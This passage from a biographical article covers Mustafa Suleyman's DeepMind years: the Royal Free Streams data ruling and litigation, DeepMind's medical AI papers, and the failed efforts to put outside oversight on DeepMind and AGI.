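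A reasonable answer to the one-in-six argument is that nobody knows in advance which patients will develop kidney injury, and the formula needs earlier results for those who do. But the formula looks back only one year, while the agreement provided for five years of records, and DeepMind received up to four. Doctors' need to see a patient's medical history might justify some of the excess. Even so, the Royal Free asked DeepMind in 2016–17 to delete everything from before about November 2014, which suggests that Streams could work without it.

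### The regulator's finding

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in Britain, investigated for a year and ruled on 3 July 2017 that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. The finding was formally against the trust because the trust controlled the data and DeepMind processed it on the trust's behalf. The commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, said in the ICO's announcement, *Royal Free* (2017), that patients would not have reasonably expected their information to be used this way and that the trust should have been far more open.

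The central legal question was whether testing Streams counted as "direct care". NHS staff can share records for a patient's own treatment without asking each time, because the law treats the patient as having consented. The ICO decided that safety testing of a new app was not direct care. It required the trust to establish a proper legal basis for the project, assess the effects on privacy and commission an audit, but did not impose a fine.

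The amount of data DeepMind used in the tests is still disputed. The ICO found that DeepMind had processed about 1.6 million patients' records. Hughes testified that all those records were in the app during the tests, but that clinicians opened the records of only 200 to 300 patients, and that earlier development had used invented data. Both statements could be true, because data protection law counts holding a record as processing it, even if nobody looks at it.

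DeepMind answered the same day with *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*. The company admitted that it had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and its data rules, and had thought about what clinicians wanted without making itself accountable to patients and the public. "We got that wrong, and we need to do better," it wrote. It also said its first agreement should have been more detailed and it should have publicised the work in 2015.

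DeepMind added that no one had raised issues about the safety or security of the data. This was a generous reading, since Digital Health's *Royal Free and Google DeepMind trial did not comply with DPA* lists the four principles that the ICO found breached, one of which requires proper technical and organisational controls, including an adequate contract with whoever processes the data.

By then the partners had replaced that contract. In November 2016 Stephen Powis, the Royal Free's medical director, sent the new agreements to the National Data Guardian, who advises the NHS on confidentiality. His letter, *NDG Covering Letter* (2016), was copied to Suleyman and is one of the few documents that connect him directly to these dealings. The law firm Linklaters carried out the audit and concluded in May 2018 that the trust had not breached its duty of confidence. The National Data Guardian disagreed,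 and still did not accept that testing the app was direct care.

The audit also recommended ending a January 2016 memorandum in which DeepMind and the trust had planned a wide-ranging partnership. DeepMind agreed in *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams*, describing the memorandum as no longer relevant to its work.

### *Prismall v Google*

Andrew Prismall, a former Royal Free patient, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of everyone whose records they had received. He dropped his first claim, under data protection law, after the Supreme Court blocked a similar case against Google in 2021. The High Court struck out his second claim, for misuse of private information, in May 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024.

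Prismall lost because he had sued on behalf of a whole group. One person can do this only if all the group's members have the same interest, and both sides accepted that each of the 1.6 million people needed a realistic claim. The courts therefore had to consider the weakest imaginable case, such as someone who went to hospital once with a bruised leg and described the visit on social media. The whole action failed because that person would have little privacy left to lose and so no realistic claim.

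Google and DeepMind were not cleared of wrongdoing. In their appeal judgment in *Prismall v Google UK Ltd*, Sharp, Davies and Dingemans (2024) stressed that they were not deciding whether individual patients had valid claims. They also rebuked Google for citing newspaper interviews that two patients had given to help others, when Google had taken large quantities of records "for its own commercial purposes" without consent. Google and DeepMind maintain that they used the data only for Streams, a claim no court has tested at trial.

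### Reading eye scans

The programme's machine learning research used other patients' data. Pearse Keane, a consultant at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, contacted Suleyman after reading about DeepMind, and Moorfields and DeepMind announced a partnership in July 2016. Moorfields was taking more 3D retinal scans than its specialists could readily interpret, which delayed treatment for people at risk of going blind.

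Jeffrey De Fauw and colleagues, including Suleyman, published the results in *Nature Medicine* in August 2018. The system worked in two stages. One neural network, trained on 877 scans that experts had marked by hand, turned each scan into a map of the eye's tissues and any signs of disease. A second network, trained on 14,884 scans, used the map to recommend how urgently the patient should see a specialist. A doctor could inspect the map to see the basis for the recommendation.

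The researchers tested the system on 997 patients whose correct referral they had established from later records. It was wrong in 5.5% of cases. The best two of eight human experts were wrong in 6.7% and 6.8%, even though they could also consult a photograph of the eye and the patient's notes. The system matched leading specialists, though the difference is too small to show that it was better than them.

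The eye-scan system's error rate rose to 46.6% on scans from a different make of machine. The two-stage design made this fairly easy to correct because only the mapping network needed retraining, and errors then fell to 3.4% in a test on 116 patients. A hospital that bought such a system would have to test it on its own equipment first. The study used past scans from one hospital group, so it could not show whether using the system would help patients keep more of their sight.

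### Predicting kidney injury

On 31 July 2019, the day the emergency department evaluation of Streams came out, *Nature* published a paper on DeepMind's attempt to predict kidney injury. Nenad Tomašev was the first author, and Suleyman was again a co-author. If alerts based on creatinine come too late, a prediction might give doctors time to prevent the damage.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs supplied anonymised records of 703,782 adults. The researchers trained a neural network to read each patient's history in order and estimate, every six hours, the risk of kidney injury in the next 48 hours. They set aside about a tenth of the patients for testing. The network predicted 55.8% of all episodes among hospital patients, and 90.2% of those serious enough to lead to dialysis.

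These results came with two false alerts for every correct one. Whether that is acceptable depends on how doctors respond. An extra blood test costs little, but staff using Streams were already complaining about unnecessary alerts, and staff who receive too many may start to ignore them.

A more serious limitation was that only about 6% of the patients were women, and the network performed less well for them. Jie Cao and colleagues at the University of Michigan rebuilt a similar model and reported in 2022 that it was worse at predicting kidney injury in women than in men, both among veterans and at their own hospital. Retraining on a more balanced group largely fixed the problem at the hospital but not among the veterans.

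Suleyman's name on these papers is good evidence that he backed the research, but not that he designed the networks or analysed the data. Both papers have around thirty authors, and he led the division where many of them worked. There is no sign that the prediction system replaced the NHS formula in Streams.

### The move to Google Health

In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join a new health division at Google. Powles objected that this broke a promise. DeepMind had said in 2016 that it operated autonomously from Google and that patients' data would never be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services.

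DeepMind replied that the move did not change the hospitals' control of the data. This was right in a narrow sense, since moving a team does not connect anyone's medical record to their Google account. But people had reason to take the assurance more broadly, as a promise that DeepMind would act as a barrier between the NHS and Google. The contracts had never provided much of one, since the 2015 agreement was with Google UK itself. Most of the trusts working with DeepMind agreed to transfer their contracts in 2019, but Yeovil District Hospital chose not to.

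The move also ended the independent review panel. DeepMind had invited nine public figures, chaired by the former MP Julian Huppert, to scrutinise DeepMind Health and publish their findings. They were unpaid and free to criticise, and in 2018 they pressed DeepMind to be clearer about its business model and its relationship with Google. But they could not block decisions, and DeepMind could dissolve the panel. It did so, arguing that a panel set up to oversee a British programme was unlikely to suit a global one.

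The Royal Free stopped using Streams to detect kidney injury around November 2019. Google announced in 2021 that it would retire the app, and the hospital had stopped using it entirely by 31 January 2023.

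## Beneficial AI and the search for outside oversight, 2014–2019

While Suleyman ran Applied AI, he was one of DeepMind's main public voices on ethics. He argued that AI would help with the world's hardest social problems and that people would stay in control of it. In private, he and his co-founders spent years in talks with Google, trying to prevent it from having sole control of what they built. Suleyman left DeepMind before the talks ended, and they did not succeed.

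### Human-level AI as a distant prospect

For 2015, the website Edge asked a large group of scientists and writers what they thought about machines that think, and DeepMind's founders sent a joint answer. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015), in *General Purpose Learning Machines*, wrote that AI was making rapid progress and would bring vast benefits if people applied it with care. But they dismissed predictions that human-level AI was imminent, expecting it to take "a generation of talented researchers" with plenty of computing power. They saw the delay as an advantage because it would give the field time to deal with "the many subtle safety and ethical questions that will arise".

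Suleyman kept to this forecast. In December 2016 he told a London conference that general AI was at least a couple of decades away, according to Android Authority's *DeepMind CEO* (2016), which mistakenly calls him the company's chief executive.

A long wait is reassuring only if people use it to prepare. The essay proposed no preparations, although its authors had already made Google agree to an ethics and safety board.

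### "A tool that we control"

In early June 2015, at Bloomberg's AI2015 conference in London, Suleyman said existential risk had become "a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues". Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk had recently warned about the dangers of AI. Suleyman said AI would be a hugely powerful tool and that people would limit its capabilities, as they do with washing machines and tractors. Business Insider's *Google*, a news report of the talk, adds that he spent several minutes on slides about impending natural disasters, which he considered a more urgent worry.

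He was also tired of the press coverage. He found it remarkable that stories about the Terminator and "mad scientists" had come to dominate the discussion, according to a *Wall Street Journal* passage that the blogger pbokelly (2015) reproduced in *Google on Artificial-Intelligence Panic*. Reporters also credited him with a joke that people had stopped complaining that AI was a failure and started complaining that it was a success. The founders' essay had attributed it to Peter Norvig, a senior researcher at Google.

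The comparison with tractors fairly described what Applied AI made. The cooling system that later ran by itself in Google's data centres had fixed limits and an off switch. But the comparison is much weaker as an argument about AGI, which worried people like Musk. A machine's makers can limit its capabilities only if they know what those capabilities are, and the Atari program had already found a strategy for *Breakout* that nobody had taught it. A general learning system is valuable because it can find solutions its designers didn't think of, which also makes its behaviour hard to predict.

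Legg was more openly worried. He had told LessWrong in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century, ahead of an engineered pathogen. The joint essay's wording was milder than either man's own and may have been a compromise.

### The duties of technologists

In an essay for *Wired* at the start of 2018, Suleyman predicted that the ethics, safety and social impact of AI would become one of the year's most pressing areas of research. He wrote that AI could reduce or worsen inequality, and could expose or entrench human prejudice. He criticised the technology industry for replacing difficult value judgements with simple measures that it could track and optimise. Counting "likes", for example, is easier than finding out how being liked affects someone's self-esteem.

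He also called for new ways of making decisions that would include the public directly, which he thought would be a radical change for an industry used to settling such matters by itself. This is a better argument than the one about tractors because it concerns a specific fault in how technology companies work. DeepMind had the same fault, and the Information Commissioner had criticised the secrecy of its hospital project six months earlier.

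### The Partnership on AI and DeepMind Ethics & Society

Suleyman helped to set up two organisations to work on these problems. The Partnership on AI, announced in September 2016, brought together Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft. He and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft were its first co-chairs, on an interim basis. It aimed to develop good practice, explain AI to the public and give companies, academics and campaigners a place to discuss the technology's effects.

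The Partnership produced some useful work. In 2019 it warned against using the risk-assessment software then available in American criminal justice to decide whom to detain. But it could not compel its members to act. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in 2020, saying it had not found that the Partnership changed its corporate members' attitudes.

DeepMind Ethics & Society, an internal research unit led by Verity Harding and Sean Legassick, launched in October 2017. It was meant to help technologists put ethics into practice and help society anticipate the effects of AI. Its outside fellows included the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Diane Coyle. The unit funded research and some public consultation, including citizens' juries run by the Royal Society of Arts, but there is no sign that it or its fellows could stop a DeepMind project.

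Suleyman was less willing to share his own power. Hodson reports that Mike Bracken, a member of the panel that reviewed DeepMind Health, quit in December 2017 because he thought the panel was more for show than for oversight. People familiar with the episode told Hodson that Bracken had asked for the powers of a non-executive director and that Suleyman had scoffed. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. Julian Huppert, the panel's chairman, considered its members' freedom to speak publicly more radical than what Bracken had expected.

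The story of the scoffing comes from anonymous sources, but the panel certainly lacked such powers. By then, Suleyman and his co-founders had asked Google to accept outsiders who could outvote the company.

### The safety board meets at SpaceX

The ethics and safety board that the founders had demanded from Google met in August 2015, about a year and a half after the sale, at Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. In his 2023 biography of Musk, Walter Isaacson writes that this was the board's first and only meeting and that Musk came away with a very low opinion of the exercise.

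Musk was a poor choice of overseer. He had invested in DeepMind to monitor the development of AI, and in December 2015 he helped found OpenAI, a rival laboratory. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, partly because its founders did not want Google to control AGI.

Hodson's account seems to conflict with this, since one of his sources still said in 2019 that the board gave DeepMind "solid legal backing" to keep control of its most important technology. But the contract covered only AGI, so it could remain in force for years without the board acting. A board that never meets is still a weak safeguard, because somebody has to decide when AGI has arrived.

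### Project Mario

The founders then tried to change how DeepMind itself was governed. In 2015 Google reorganised under a new holding company, Alphabet, which meant DeepMind could leave Google and become a separate company under Alphabet, as the self-driving car project soon did. Mallaby reports that the talks were code-named Project Mario.

The founders wanted a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If it decided by simple majority and each company's members voted together, either company would need two of the independents to win a vote. Alphabet would have kept funding DeepMind while accepting that it might be outvoted on how to use the results. In 2016, the two sides got as far as a term sheet, an outline of a deal's main conditions.

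In November 2016 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, objected to separating DeepMind from Google. He had spent much of that year saying that Google was entering an "AI-first" world, so it was a bad time to ask him to give up control of its most famous AI laboratory. Other Alphabet executives, including the finance chief, Ruth Porat, also opposed a separation. They argued that AI was strategically too important and that DeepMind, unlike the car project, had only one customer, Google.

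The founders' most ambitious proposal was the global interest company. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that it would have been a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form used by many charities, with no shareholders to take profits. It would have been legally required to consider everyone with a stake in its decisions. Its charter would have included an ethics and safety mission for developing AGI, and it could have spent "vast amounts" of its income on scientific and social work.

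This would have removed the duty to earn money for shareholders, but left open who would choose the directors and how independent they could be while Google remained the main funder.

As a fallback, the founders sought $5 billion, and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, pledged $1 billion of it. According to Hodson, DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017 after charging other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services. Without that income, it would have lost £336 million, or roughly $430 million. At that rate, $5 billion would have lasted between eleven and twelve years.

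In practice the money would have run out sooner, because DeepMind's costs were rising quickly and it relied on Google's computers. The founders also no longer owned the company. They could leave and start another one, but could not take DeepMind with them unless Google agreed. The money was therefore probably most useful as a threat in negotiations.

In 2017 Google offered to split DeepMind and take over Applied AI, which would have put Suleyman's division under the direct control he was trying to escape. That year, at a retreat in Scotland, DeepMind's leaders told their staff that they planned to break away from Google altogether. Instead, Google absorbed part of Suleyman's division in 2018, when the Streams team moved to Google Health.

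The talks lasted until 2021. In May of that year, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had ended them and that DeepMind had told its staff the month before. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of both.

### Did the 2019 advisory council kill the plan?

Suleyman has blamed the failure on a different episode, telling 80,000 Hours that Alphabet "got cold feet" about the global interest company after seeing what happened to an advisory council Google set up in 2019.

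Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Suleyman said its members could not block a technology and would have seen only what the company chose to show them, but he considered it a first step. He said it had taken two years to arrange.

One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition for her removal, citing, among other things, her views on transgender people and gay rights. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it.

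Suleyman called the campaign against James a travesty. He argued that outside oversight is impossible unless people can sit down with those they fundamentally disagree with. This is a serious point, because any group that represented the public would include people whose opinions many Google employees find offensive. The protesters could answer that Google alone had chosen the members, and that people whom AI might harm had good reason to object to an adviser who opposed their rights.

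His memory of the details is unreliable, however. He recalled that the council had nine members and that three stood down, followed by James. Google had named eight members. Only one of them, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, publicly withdrew, and James was still a member when Google closed the council.

The dates are a bigger problem for his explanation. In Mallaby's account, Pichai objected in November 2016, more than two years before Google announced the council. By 2017 Google was offering to take part of DeepMind back. Google's resistance therefore began before the council collapsed, and the talks continued for two years afterward.

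It may still have done damage by showing executives who already disliked the plan how outside oversight could embarrass them. Mallaby relied heavily on Hassabis, who had his own part in the talks to defend, but Google's commercial reasons for refusing were obvious and long-standing. Suleyman gave a better explanation earlier in the same interview. "Naturally, power doesn't want that," he said of his efforts to bring in outside oversight.

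### Why call existential risk a distraction?

Suleyman's London talk came about two months before the safety board's meeting at SpaceX. When an audience member asked about the board, he would not name its members. "We will make it public in due course," he said, according to Business Insider. The names had still not appeared when Hodson wrote about the board in 2019.

Suleyman explained his public position to 80,000 Hours in 2023, saying that talk of superintelligence had been "premature" even in 2015, 2018 and 2020 and had "isolated people that we wanted to get on our side". Policymakers who heard about machines improving themselves, or about an AI turning the world into paperclips, concluded that the subject was too speculative for them. He had more success with national security officials when he talked about people misusing AI.

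There is some support for this. He had been going to meetings on AGI safety since 2011, and he said that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies existential risk, visited DeepMind nearly every week for years. (He added that he did not think one visiting philosopher was a practical form of oversight.)

But tactics cannot be the whole explanation. In September 2023 Suleyman called existential risk "a completely bonkers distraction" from problems such as privacy, bias and facial recognition, as Confino reported in *AI's existential threat is a 'completely bonkers distraction'*. By then many prominent researchers were discussing the risk openly, so he no longer had to worry about sounding eccentric. He also told 80,000 Hours that he was not in the camp that expected a sudden "intelligence explosion".

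Suleyman seems to have thought that misuse was the urgent problem and that machines acting on their own were a problem for later. Even then, he gave a "nontrivial percentage" to some kind of existential threat within about a decade, and suggested that governments might license work on self-improving AI the way they license the handling of anthrax.

That is compatible with wanting a safety board in 2015, but harder to reconcile with Suleyman's confidence in the London talk. He assured his audience that "we" would control AI and limit its capabilities while he and his co-founders were trying to settle who would have that control.

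Suleyman still thinks, as he did in 2015, that AI should be a tool that follows instructions, but he used to present this as what would happen and by 2026 was presenting it as something people could fail to achieve. Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about 'model welfare'*, wrote that controlling something more intelligent than all of humanity was "already an immense challenge", and that it "may well be impossible" if the AI believed it was conscious and had rights. He was criticising Anthropic, which says it is unsure whether its Claude models have moral status. He repeated the criticism on a podcast, saying that promising to protect a model's welfare during training would make it "extremely difficult to control", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026). His employer, Microsoft, has a commercial interest here because it is an investor in Anthropic and, as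 Constantin (2026) notes in *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*, wants to stop paying for its models.

### Leaving DeepMind

DeepMind put Suleyman on leave in August 2019. At the time it said only that he was taking time out after ten hectic years. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in January 2021 that employees had accused him of bullying and that DeepMind had hired an outside lawyer to investigate.

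DeepMind said it had found that Suleyman's management style fell short of the standard it expected. He replied that he had accepted feedback that he drove people too hard and that his style was at times not constructive, and he apologised to those affected. DeepMind did not publish the investigation, so it is unclear how serious the individual complaints were. Neither statement connects his leave with the dispute over independence.

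He did not return to DeepMind. In December 2019 he announced that he was moving to Google, where he became a vice-president working on AI policy and products. He was working for Google when it called off the talks on DeepMind's independence. He left in 2022 to found the chatbot company Inflection AI with Hoffman, who had pledged $1 billion to help DeepMind become independent of Google.
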